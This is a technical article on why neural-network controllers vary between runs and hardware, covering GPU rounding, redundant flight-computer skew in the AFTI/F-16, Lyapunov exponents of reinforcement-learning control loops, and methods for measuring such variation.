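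Cooper and colleagues measured how much the results of individual 32-bit matrix multiplications differ between GPUs. With a standard library, none of the seven test cases gave identical results on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, but the largest differences were only 0.3 to 5 millionths of the output's scale. The consequences can be much larger with bf16. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which a language model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. A text model feeds each chosen word back as input, so one changed word can alter everything that follows.

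Some differences that look like rounding effects have another cause. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, one language model automatically received the current date with every question. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs, although all of them would have matched with a fixed date. An engineer comparing two controllers should likewise check timestamps and hidden states before attributing a disagreement to rounding.

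### When rounding changes an action

Rounding is most likely to change a choice when two options have nearly equal scores. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four language models with different batches and recorded the probability of each candidate word. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The decision margin explains most of this. With two options and a margin m, the leader's probability p and its response to a small change in the margin are

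$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta m.$$

A small change in the margin changes the probability by about a quarter of that amount at p = 0.5, where the margin is zero, but by only about a hundredth at p = 0.99, where the margin is 4.6.

A rough calculation shows how often this could matter for a controller that chooses from a list. Suppose its scores have a scale of 10 and each score differs between two copies by up to 0.00005, which is 5 millionths of that scale, the largest difference in the 32-bit tests. The copies can then choose differently only when the margin is below 0.0001. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that happens in one step in 100,000, or about once every 33 minutes at 50 steps a second. With differences of 0.4%, as from one bf16 rounding, the threshold rises to 0.08, and the margin falls below it in about one step in 125, or once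 every 2.5 seconds.

These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Real margins aren't spread evenly, later layers may enlarge or shrink a discrepancy, and a narrow margin doesn't mean the choice will change. A disagreement may be harmless, since the network rates the two options almost equally. It is dangerous mainly when the machine must commit to one option, or when the copies keep choosing differently.

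For a numerical command, the same discrepancy is usually negligible. If the steering range is half a radian, five millionths of it is about 0.00014 degrees, far less than the change caused by a reading that arrives a few milliseconds late. The discrepancy could still matter if the command is very close to a threshold or if the closed loop enlarges the difference. In the traffic-island example, a gap of one micrometre between two runs would take seven to eight seconds to grow to a metre.

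### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The simplest remedy is to hold constant everything that affects the order of the sums: the chip, the driver, the library, the kernel and the batch size. This need not slow the network down much, but any update or replacement computer may change the results. Alves and colleagues do this and also use kernels that always combine partial sums in the same order. They report 95 to 98% of the standard library's speed, though the figure comes from the company that sells the service.

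Other kernels give the same result for an input regardless of how many others share its batch. According to Cooper and colleagues, a version published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and its results still depend on the type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues' own kernels remove that dependence by choosing the order of operations from the shape of the matrices alone and using only operations that an arithmetic standard defines exactly. With these kernels, all seven test cases matched on all three GPUs. Complete language models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than with an earlier remedy, but that remedy also computes in 32 bits, so the result doesn't show how the new kernels' speed compares with ordinary inference. The new kernels cover only a network's linear layers, which do most of the computing.

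Making arithmetic repeatable can slow it down, which means the controller acts on older sensor readings. If matrix multiplication takes 40 milliseconds, slowing it by 20% adds 8 milliseconds of delay. That delay may do more harm than a rounding difference of a few millionths, since removing the difference won't make a car steer better. Repeatable arithmetic is more useful for replaying accidents and comparing redundant computers.

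Another solution is to do the sums with integers, because adding integers in any order gives the same total as long as it fits in the available bits. In the 8-bit image models that Conde and colleagues tested, only the stored weights were integers, and all 100 of Emu3.5's images still changed when they were generated in batches.

### Choosing the number format from a safety proof

A fixed-point number is an integer with an implied binary point. If it has π binary digits after the point and the computer cuts off the rest, the error is at most 2^−π. More digits make the result more accurate but generally require more hardware or time. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) use a safety proof to determine how much error the machine can tolerate, then choose the number format to stay within that limit.

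They begin with a mathematical model of the machine and a rule that defines which actions are safe. In their simplest example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v for the next T seconds. It stays safe if

$$p - Tv \ge 0.$$

If the robot can only move forward, the only safe speed at the wall under this rule is exactly zero, and a rounding error that makes it slightly positive causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't solve the problem, because repeated small errors could still bring the robot to the wall and then past it. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose a speed that satisfies p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

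The next step is to prove that the particular controller follows the rule even with any error up to δ. For an example controller, the proof allowed errors of up to 0.25 in both the speed and the measured distance. A 32-bit fixed-point version was far more accurate than necessary, with a rounding error of at most 0.0000054. An automatic tool then found a version that used at most 17 bits and still met the limit. On a programmable chip, this reduced the computing time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

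The benefit was much smaller for actual neural networks. A cruise-control network with 256 units could tolerate an error of 1.0 in its commanded acceleration, but the tool still needed 31 or 32 bits for each number. This saved 3.66% of the bits but no time. Two networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid collisions needed 42 bits when all numbers used the same format. The researchers also had to revise the original cruise-control rule, because it was safe only if the car could apply its maximum braking exactly.

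Another cruise-control network chooses between braking, holding its speed relative to the car in front, and accelerating. Extra precision can't completely rule out a different choice near a tie, so the proof shows that the network stays safe wherever an error within the limit could change the choice. Two copies may therefore disagree while both remain safe, and a system that treats every disagreement as a fault would then raise a false alarm. The guarantee has no time limit, but it requires an accurate model of the machine.

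### Channels that read at different moments

Even with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, two channels give different commands if they receive different readings. The time offset between their computing cycles, called skew, changes during operation because each computer has its own clock and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed.

A synchronised system removes most of the skew by making the computers wait for a shared signal. Regenie and colleagues describe such a system in NASA's F-8, an experimental aircraft with three flight computers that ran every 20 milliseconds. The skew between the computers was typically below 10 microseconds, and all three worked on the same data. Supporters of unsynchronised systems argue that independent computers are better protected against lightning, electromagnetic interference and battle damage. A shared signal also makes each computer rely on the others.

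Without synchronisation, the channels' internal states can drift apart. Take the one-number memory described earlier, with the update h′ = ah + by, and suppose two channels receive readings that differ by a constant d. The difference between their memories approaches

$$\frac{b\,d}{1-a}.$$

With b = 0.1, this equals d when a = 0.9 and 10d when a = 0.99. When a = 1, the memory is an integrator, which adds up its input without decay, and the difference grows without limit. Many conventional controllers use integrators to remove steady errors. A recurrent network may also learn to hold information for a long time, so its copies could drift apart in the same way.

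### The AFTI/F-16

In the early 1980s, NASA and the US military tested the AFTI/F-16, a modified fighter that was unstable in pitch and needed continuous computer control. It used conventional control laws rather than a neural network, and had three digital channels and a simpler analogue backup. Earlier designs needed four channels to keep working normally after any two failures, and the engineers wanted to achieve this with three.

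The channels were not synchronised and ran in cycles of about 16 milliseconds. They exchanged sensor readings and averaged them, but because of timing differences they could average slightly different values. During early ground tests, the control laws' high gains enlarged these differences until healthy channels appeared to have failed. The engineers reduced the gains, but false alarms still occurred during rapid manoeuvres, so they made the tolerance depend on how fast the signals were changing. Later, vibration from firing the gun on the ground caused more false alarms.

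Regenie and colleagues attribute seven of the nine flight-control failures in the first 177 flight hours to skew. Software switches in the control laws selected different calculations for different conditions. When the channels crossed a switching condition at different times, they briefly used different calculations, and the comparison software flagged the mismatch as a hardware fault.

Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, describes the most serious case, on flight 44. Slightly different air measurements gave the integrators in the three channels different starting values, and their commands diverged. Each channel then declared the other two failed. The system should have switched to the analogue backup, but the designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible, and a software oversight prevented the switch.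 The pilot could not reset the system but landed safely with one digital channel in control. No hardware had failed. The engineers had known that skew might make several channels appear to fail but accepted the risk.

Testing did not reliably reveal such problems. After one false alarm, the engineers changed the software so that the channels would vote on the position of a roll-control switch. The new software passed extensive simulation, but the alarm returned on the first flight that repeated the conditions, because a coding error had left the software using the old, unvoted value. The simulation had missed the problem because it did not include sensor noise and its random timing skew had not produced the harmful combination. Mackall concludes that the system had become untestable, because nobody could try every possible timing relationship between the computers.

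Unsynchronised channels don't always cause trouble. An experimental backup program on the F-8 had three unsynchronised channels and showed no anomalies in ground or flight tests. Each channel used its own sensors and exchanged no data with the others, and the control laws were simple. Regenie and colleagues conclude that synchronisation alone does not determine reliability, and that complexity is a major factor.

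### Setting the threshold

Suppose a signal changes at a rate of at most r, the skew is at most σ, and the controller has gain K. The channels' readings then differ by at most rσ. With ε for the difference caused by rounding, their commands can differ by

$$|u_1 - u_2| \le K r \sigma + \varepsilon.$$

To avoid false alarms, the threshold θ must be at least this large. But skew may also hide part of a real fault, so the comparison is certain to detect an error of size F in one channel's command only if

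$$F > \theta + K r \sigma + \varepsilon.$$

In an invented example, an aircraft's controller moves the tail surface by 0.5 degrees for each degree per second of pitch rate. The skew between two copies of the controller is up to 16 milliseconds, and rounding is negligible. The pitch rate changes by up to 2 degrees per second every second in gentle flight, and by up to 40 in a hard manoeuvre. Skew can therefore make the commands from two healthy copies differ by up to 0.016 degrees in gentle flight and 0.32 degrees in the manoeuvre.

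| Threshold | False alarms in the manoeuvre | Errors sure to be caught in gentle flight | Errors sure to be caught in the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05° | Possible | Above 0.07° | Above 0.37° |
| Fixed at 0.32° | None | Above 0.34° | Above 0.64° |
| Adjusted to the rate of change | None | Above 0.03° | Above 0.64° |

The adjusted threshold, similar to the solution in the AFTI/F-16, catches small errors in gentle flight without causing false alarms in the manoeuvre. But the errors it lets through are largest during rapid motion, when they may do the most harm. Requiring a mismatch to last several cycles also reduces false alarms, but waiting for five 16-millisecond cycles delays the response to a real fault by 80 milliseconds. Synchronising the channels to within 10 microseconds would reduce the expected difference in the manoeuvre to 0.0002 degrees, so a much lower threshold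 would suffice.

For a neural network, K must be the largest gain anywhere between the two readings. For the lane-keeping network with the extra unit, a threshold based on the gain below the bend could be six times too small. The formula also assumes that the channels have the same hidden state. If they don't, the threshold must allow for that difference too, and with an integrator, any fixed threshold will eventually be too small.

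When the network chooses from a list, comparing only the chosen actions can't distinguish a near-tie from a fault. The channels could exchange their scores as well. If no score has a gain above L and rounding changes each score by at most ε, healthy channels with the same hidden state can choose differently only when each one's margin is at most

$$2(L r \sigma + \varepsilon).$$

A disagreement with a larger margin in either channel indicates a fault or a difference in memory. When both margins are smaller, the system needs a shared rule for choosing one action, such as following a designated channel.

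If the channels receive identical readings, start from the same hidden state and use repeatable arithmetic, the threshold for disagreement can be zero. Any difference between their outputs then indicates a fault, such as the bad memory that Alves and colleagues found. But identical copies share design errors, and comparing them cannot detect an error that makes them all choose the same wrong action. The F-8's backup ran different software from the main system, so their commands could not be compared bit for bit, and the backup took over only when the main channels failed.

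## When do small differences grow as the controller keeps acting?

A rounding difference of a few millionths between two flight computers matters only if later steps enlarge it. In a closed loop, the difference may shrink or grow at each step, depending on the combination of the network and the machine it controls. Two runs can therefore diverge even when the controller has a low gain, as in the traffic-island example.

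### The Lyapunov exponent

Let δ_t be the distance, at step t, between the machine's states in two runs that start slightly differently. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\;\frac{\ln(\delta_t/\delta_0)}{t}.$$

The inner limit shrinks the starting difference toward zero, and the outer limit averages its growth over a very long run. While the difference stays small, each step multiplies it by about e^λ₁ on average. In the traffic-island example, λ₁ is about 1.92 per second, or 0.038 per 20-millisecond step.

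A state with N numbers has N exponents. Imagine a tiny ball of starting states, which the loop gradually stretches and squeezes into an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The longest axis grows in proportion to e^(λ₁t), and the volume in proportion to e^(λ_Σ t), where λ_Σ is the sum of all the exponents. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify control loops by the signs of these two numbers:

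| λ₁ | λ_Σ | Name | Nearby runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate, but stay within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate without such a limit |

A chaotic loop can have no randomness and still be hard to predict. It follows exactly the same path whenever it starts from exactly the same state, but a useful long-term forecast isn't possible if that state is known only approximately.

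The signs alone don't prove that a loop is chaotic. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) notes that an unstable equilibrium can also have a positive exponent. The traffic island is an example, because the two cars leave the midline once and never return. According to *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008), a well-known definition of chaos requires sensitivity to the starting state and two other conditions, but applied scientists usually test only for sensitivity.

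### How Benettin's method estimates the exponents

Comparing two long runs gives a poor estimate of the growth rate, because the difference stops growing once it is as large as the machine's range of motion. It also can't measure the smaller exponents, because almost every disturbance turns towards the direction of fastest growth.

Suppose the state has two numbers. Each step doubles any error in the first number, adds any error in the second to it, and then cuts the error in the second to a quarter. An error of (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) after one step. An error of (0, 1) becomes (1, 0.25) after one step and about (2.25, 0.06) after two, when it points in almost the same direction as the first error.

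A method that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980 solves both problems. It starts with one tiny disturbance for each number in the state, all at right angles, and lets them evolve for n steps. It then keeps the direction of the first disturbance and subtracts from the second any part that lies along the first, so (1, 0.25) in the example becomes (0, 0.25). Each further disturbance loses the parts that lie along the earlier ones. The method records the factor r by which each disturbance has stretched, shrinks or enlarges it to its original length, and continues the run. After M rounds, the estimate for exponent i is

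$$\lambda_i \approx \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln r_{i,j}.$$

In the example, the exponents are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 0.25 = −1.39. Their sum is −0.69, so a small area of starting states halves at each step. These signs match the chaotic row of the table, but the first number in the state can grow without limit. The classification works only if something confines the motion, such as the ground or a robot's joint limits.

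### Young and Pugeault's measurements

Young and Pugeault applied this method to seven simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In the three simple tasks, the controller moves a point to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up and then balances it. In the other four, the controller makes a two-legged Walker stand, walk or run, or makes a Cheetah run. The state consists of four numbers in the simple tasks and 18 in the Walker and Cheetah tasks.

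The researchers trained controllers with three reinforcement-learning methods: SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which also learns a model that predicts the future. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 63 controllers. From each of 20 starting states per controller, they disturbed the state by 0.0001 in each dimension and ran the loop for 1,000 steps, re-orthogonalising the disturbances every 10 steps.

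SAC and TD3 were stable on the three simple tasks, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three methods were chaotic on the four Walker and Cheetah tasks, even though they earned high rewards. A controller that took no action had an exponent of zero on every task, so the trained networks affected the loop's stability.

Young and Pugeault attribute the stable results to the reward, which in the simple tasks favours keeping the machine in one place. The methods are harder to compare because SAC and TD3 trained for 5 million steps and Dreamer V3 for 1 million.

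For Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk, the exponent was 0.1614. Read as a rate per step, which is how the formula counts time, this means that a small difference grows by about 17.5% at each step. The time it takes to grow from d to D is

$$t = \frac{\ln(D/d)}{\lambda_1}.$$

A difference of 0.0001 therefore grows to 1 in about 57 steps, and a rounding difference of 5 millionths would take about 76. For a joint angle in radians, a difference of 1 is about 57 degrees, so in practice growth slows before this point. Better sensors help little, because reducing the starting error tenfold delays the separation by only 14 steps.

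### Penalising the spread of predicted futures

To make Dreamer V3 more stable, Young and Pugeault changed how it trains. Its predictive model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same start give different futures. They generated three futures at a time and added the variance of the predicted states S and the model's internal states H to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S_t)+\operatorname{Var}(H_t)\big].$$

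So the network learns to tend toward actions whose consequences the model predicts consistently. The next table shows the results before and after this change, with times calculated from the formula above.

| Task | Exponent | Steps for 0.0001 to reach 1 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → never | 870 → 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 | 979 → 971 |
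| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 | 781 → 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 | 973 → 962 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 | 949 → 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 | 646 → 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 | 738 → 675 |

Only Pointmass became stable. The exponent fell by more than half on Walker Stand and by 13% on Walker Walk, but it rose on Cartpole Swingup. Each entry covers only three trained networks, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

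The researchers also added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The modified networks earned clearly more reward than the originals on four of them, but about the same on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. Of the six, the exponent had fallen most on Walker Stand, and it had risen on Cartpole Swingup, one of the tasks that improved. Changes in the exponent therefore predicted poorly which tasks would benefit under noise. The penalty may help by making the network avoid situations that the model predicts badly, which is different from making nearby runs converge.

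### Measurements from 2026

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) measured a new set of controllers for the Walker and a simulated humanoid, using 100 starting states and a different estimation method based on the loop's Jacobians. SAC was again chaotic on the Walker, and its exponents were even higher on Humanoid Walk and Humanoid Run, at about 0.2. These results extend the earlier ones but are not an independent replication, because they come from the same two researchers.

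The paper attributes the growth of small differences to a reward that leaves much of the motion unconstrained. In Humanoid Walk, the reward depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, so it does not train the network to correct differences elsewhere in the body. The researchers therefore ran each trained controller from 128 starts and used its highest-reward run as a reference. They then trained the network further with a new reward for following that run. At each step, the software finds the point on the reference run closest to the current observation and takes the next point as the target. The reward is 1 if the next observation matches the target and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

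| Method and task | Exponent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, Walker Walk | 0.0661 → 0.0047 | 976 → 974 |
| SAC, Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 → 0.0034 | 920 → 940 |
| SAC, Humanoid Run | 0.2058 → 0.0040 | 282 → 346 |
| PPO, Walker Walk | 0.0455 → 0.0526 | 961 → 904 |
| PPO, Humanoid Stand | 0.0116 → 0.0036 | 84 → 13 |

For SAC, the exponent fell by a factor of 8 to 56 across six tasks. For PPO, another common training method, it fell by a factor of about three at most, and on Walker Walk it rose. The paper claims a reduction of about ten times for both methods.

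Exponents as low as 0.004 may not indicate exponential growth. If two walkers differ slightly in speed, the gap between them grows in proportion to time. A thousandfold linear increase over 1,000 steps gives an exponent of ln(1,000)/1,000, or about 0.007.

The researchers acknowledge that the method has limits. The network may not converge to the reference run from a very different start, and the reference run may itself pass through states that are hard to control. A good target is also harder to find when observations omit part of the state.

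### Why the total reward can become jagged

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much. Discounting therefore reduces the effect of diverging runs on the return. Wang and colleagues asked when this reduction is strong enough.

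Suppose two runs start a distance δ apart and separate fully after T = ln(1/δ)/λ₁ steps. From then on, their rewards may be unrelated, and the discount on those later rewards is

$$\gamma^T = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda_1}.$$

If λ₁ is below −ln γ, discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the trajectories separate, and the return changes at most in proportion to δ. Above that threshold, the researchers can guarantee only that the return changes by no more than a constant times δ^α, where α is called the Hölder exponent. When α is below 1, the graph of the return can be fractal, with jagged detail at every scale.

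For γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01005, which is below every exponent that Young and Pugeault measured for the original Dreamer V3. At λ₁ = 0.1614, α is about 0.062. With a starting difference of 0.0001, 56% of the discounted weight then falls after the runs have separated. Halving the bound on the change in return would require a starting difference about 68,000 times smaller.

Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for small changes to the network's weights. Policy-gradient training estimates which small change to the weights will improve the return. If the return is fractal at the current weights, such a change may not exist, and a tiny update can make a good controller much worse.

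They tested this on networks with random weights. For an inverted pendulum, the return was smooth. For an acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. For a one-legged hopping robot, the return followed almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 but was jagged at γ = 0.99. Training with a lower discount factor would smooth the return, but the network would give less weight to distant consequences.

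The theorem implies that the return can be a fractal above the threshold, not that it always is, as Young and Pugeault write. For example, if every state earns the same reward, the return is smooth however chaotic the motion is. Wang and colleagues note that the return over a finite number of steps is smooth if the machine's equations are, although it may still be extremely steep. Random noise can also blur the finest detail in the return. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, argue that sensor and process noise make fully deterministic chaos a special case in practice.

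### Are diverging paths dangerous?

An unpredictable path is dangerous only if some of the possible paths are unsafe. For example, two walkers can be out of step while both stay upright. This is an objection to Young and Pugeault, who argue that nobody can guarantee safe behaviour in a chaotic loop, because small measurement errors make its long-term path unpredictable.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate the difference with the logistic map, a formula that repeatedly replaces a number s with ms(1 − s). With m = 4, paths that start 0.0001 apart separate in about 13 steps, which makes an individual path unpredictable. Its long-run statistics are still predictable, because almost every starting value leads to a path that spends a third of its time above 0.75. A walking robot's joint angles could likewise be chaotic without the robot ever falling, if its paths stay in a region that contains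 no falls.

In simulation, for example, Dreamer V3's exponents for the states were positive on the simple tasks, but Young and Pugeault found that the rewards converged. The cart and pole kept moving along different paths within a region that earned high reward.

On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, however, the rewards diverged too. When Young and Pugeault changed the starting torso angle of a SAC walker by 0.0005 degrees, the runs separated visibly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. In the 2026 paper, a SAC humanoid fell over, while the fine-tuned version stayed upright from the same start. The paper attributes a 9% average gain in the humanoids' reward to fewer such falls, but it doesn't count them. Most of the gain comes from Humanoid Run, where the result after fine-tuning was very uncertain.

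Good average scores can hide such runs. Young and Pugeault report an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. If a fifth of a walker's runs ended in a fall with a score of 200 and the rest scored 976, the interquartile mean would be 976, while the ordinary mean would be 821.

A low exponent doesn't prove that a controller is safe either. The PPO humanoids had exponents of only about 0.01, but they had probably barely learned the tasks, since their rewards were 12 to 84 out of 1,000. A robot lying on the floor can also have a low exponent, because a small push changes little about how it moves afterward.

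Exponents also describe only very small disturbances. In *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures*, Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues (2021) studied two simple model walkers that descend a slope without a controller. They kept only gaits that recover from tiny pushes, then measured the largest step up or down that each walker could survive. For the model with curved feet, they also measured the largest push or pull. The usual divergence exponent did not predict these limits well in that model. Of the other measures they tried, only one, based on the moment the foot hits the ground, was reasonably consistent across both models. A robot that corrects every small sensor error may therefore still fall when it trips.

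As with a network's memory, a difference can grow in a short burst even when its average growth rate is negative. A difference that grows at an exponential rate of 0.2 per step during a 50-step manoeuvre is about 22,000 times larger by the end, even if it shrinks again afterwards. *UF-RNN* (2025) found such bursts in the predicted internal states of a robot's recurrent network at key stages of a task. The paper interprets them as moments when several futures are possible, so a burst may also occur when the robot has a legitimate choice between movements.

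A machine that is unstable by itself can be safe with a good controller. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured exponents in open loop, with commands that don't change in response to a disturbance. They rewarded simulated machines for reaching states where these exponents are large but the controller can still keep control. With no other reward, four kinds of pendulum learned to stand almost fully upright. When forward speed was also rewarded, walking and hopping robots moved upright instead of bouncing or scooting along the ground, as they did with the speed reward alone.

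Young and Pugeault's exponents include the controller's corrections, so they aren't comparable with open-loop exponents. But a robot that carries out an action chunk without using new sensor readings is in open loop until the chunk ends. A body that balances like a one-metre inverted pendulum has an open-loop exponent of about 3.1 per second. Starting at rest, a lean of 1 degree grows to 2.5 degrees during a half-second chunk, before the network can respond.

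## How is the variation measured on a given controller?

An engineer can first test the network alone, then add the rest of the machine. Each step below changes only one thing, so any difference in the output has a known cause.

| Step | What the engineer varies | What stays fixed | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat one input | Nothing at first, then the computer's other workload | Reading, hidden state, random seed | Largest change in output, slowest latencies |
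| 2. Replay a recorded log | Timestamps, missing frames or the hidden state | All other recorded inputs | Change in action per millisecond, rate of changed decisions |
| 3. Differentiate the network | Nothing, since software calculates the slope | Each recorded input | Local gain, and where in the log it is highest |
| 4. Make paired runs in simulation | One small, known difference | Scene, seeds, network | Time until the runs separate, changed outcomes |
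| 5. Delay the real machine | Added latency, then jitter around the same average | Task, starting positions, network | Success rate at each setting |

### Testing the network alone

If the same input gives different outputs when repeated, the cause is the arithmetic, an unfixed random seed or a hardware fault. The engineer should find the cause before continuing, because it would affect every later step.

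Repeating the same input while other programs compete for the computer can reveal a timing problem even when the output is stable. In *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier on a small computer, using either its graphics processor or its ordinary processor. Over 107,500 inferences, no class probability moved by more than 0.025 from its value on the idle machine. Under a heavy mixed workload, however, the 99th-percentile latency was 10.9 milliseconds on the graphics processor and 165.1 on the ordinary one, which had a deadline of 100. The article's latency curve for the ordinary processor crosses 100 milliseconds at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of those inferences were late, rather than the one in a hundred that Swami says would break the control loop.

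The two set-ups also differed in software and number format, and the network did not control anything. Swami counted an output as unstable if a probability changed by more than 0.05. The accompanying preprint, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), describes this threshold as a proposed value that needs clinical validation. A controller would need a threshold based on how much output variation its machine can tolerate.

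*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for driving computers, measures latency at the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks. Its designers chose that level partly because a test at that level takes about a day, and a higher percentile would need more samples. At 50 steps a second, a controller exceeds its 99.9th-percentile latency about once every 20 seconds.

For the replay, the engineer feeds recorded inputs to the network, feeds them again with one input changed, and compares the actions. Changing a timestamp tests only how the software uses timestamps. To imitate an image that comes 10 milliseconds late, the engineer needs the image the camera would have taken at that later moment, so it helps to record images more often than the controller runs.

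Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, ran a driving system's planning module alone by replaying recorded messages between the system's modules. This reproduced the 658 collision failures that full simulations had found, gave the same result every time, and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44 to 78%. As in the memory tests, though, a replayed log doesn't change in response to the controller's actions.

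Automatic differentiation, the technique that also computes the slopes used in training, gives the exact slope of the action with respect to every input at one point. If y_i(δ) is input i when the reading comes δ late, the change in action per unit of lateness is

$$\frac{da}{d\delta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{dy_i}{d\delta}.$$

For the lane-keeping car that drifts at 0.5 metres per second, each millisecond of delay changes the output by 0.0015 through the offset and by 0.04 through the wrong drift estimate. The total of 0.0415 per millisecond correctly predicts the change of 0.415 for a reading 10 milliseconds late. The slope at one input doesn't account for a nearby bend, like the one in the version with the extra unit, so the engineer should also test shifts as large as the machine's real jitter.

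For a controller that picks from a list, the useful slope is how fast the decision margin changes. If the margin is 0.2 and shrinks by 0.01 per millisecond of delay, the choice should change at a delay of about 20 milliseconds.

### Testing the whole loop

Paired runs, which are identical except for one disturbance, measure the sensitivity of the closed loop directly. *NeuralExplorer* (2020) changes the starting state, but the disturbance could also be one late sensor reading or a small change in the hidden state. A single pair shows only what happens from one starting state, so the engineer needs to test many, including some in which the machine is turning hard or about to choose between options.

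The engineer adds delay to the real machine in steps until performance drops, as Black and colleagues did in their tests of real-time chunking. The report should give the machine's speed and the total delay from sensor reading to action, including the latency present before any was added. Testing the delay settings in random order prevents the effects of a draining battery or a warming motor from being mistaken for effects of delay.

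A separate sweep should vary the delay from step to step while keeping its average constant, since alternating between intervals can destabilise a loop that is stable when any one of them is held constant.

### What the measures can hide

The rate of changed decisions is the share of input pairs for which the controller chooses different options. A harmless change between two equally good options counts the same as a turn towards an obstacle, so the engineer should also look at the consequences of each change.

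Total variation adds up the changes in the action over a run of N steps:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{k=2}^{N} |a_k - a_{k-1}|.$$

A steering command that rises evenly from 0 to 10 degrees over 100 steps has a total variation of 10, and so does one that jumps by 10 degrees in a single step. Frequency-weighted smoothness distinguishes them. It splits the signal into oscillations and gives the fast ones more weight:

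$$S = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i,$$

where M_i is the strength of the oscillation at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of actions per second. A lower value means a smoother signal.

Neither measure detects delay. If every command arrives 200 milliseconds late but is otherwise unchanged, both scores stay the same, although the car may leave the road. Filtering the commands can improve both scores while adding delay.

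Averages also hide rare jumps. Suppose the steering changes by 0.1 degrees at each of 9,999 steps and by 30 degrees at one other step. The mean change is 0.103 degrees, almost the same as without the jump. Reporting the largest change and a high percentile alongside the mean helps reveal such jumps.

The time until paired runs separate is the first step at which the distance between them exceeds a chosen limit D. This time depends on D and on the initial difference, so both should be reported with it. For very small differences, a Lyapunov exponent summarises the same growth as a rate. Some pairs won't separate before the test ends, and leaving them out would make the controller look more sensitive than it is. The result also depends on how distance is defined. If two cars follow the same path at 20 metres per second but one is a tenth of a second ahead, they are 2 metres apart at any moment,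 yet comparing their distances from the lane centre would show no difference.

### Simulators that vary by themselves

Comparing paired runs requires that two undisturbed runs in the simulator come out the same. Many driving simulations don't meet this condition. Amini, Naseri and Nejati ran each of their randomly generated driving tests ten times without changing anything, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). They call a test hard flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others, and soft flaky if only its score varies. They checked up to four requirements per test, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other cars. The table gives the requirement with the most hard flaky tests in each set-up.

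| Simulator | Driving system | Tests | Hard flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Conventional controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, neural networks combined with a conventional controller | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, one network from sensors to commands | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, with traffic and obstacles | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

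The conventional controller in the first row shows that flaky results don't require a neural network. The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the difference between them shows that the task also has a large effect. A flaky-test rate applies to a particular combination of simulator, controller and task, so the higher rate for Transfuser than for Pylot doesn't prove that Transfuser's network is the cause.

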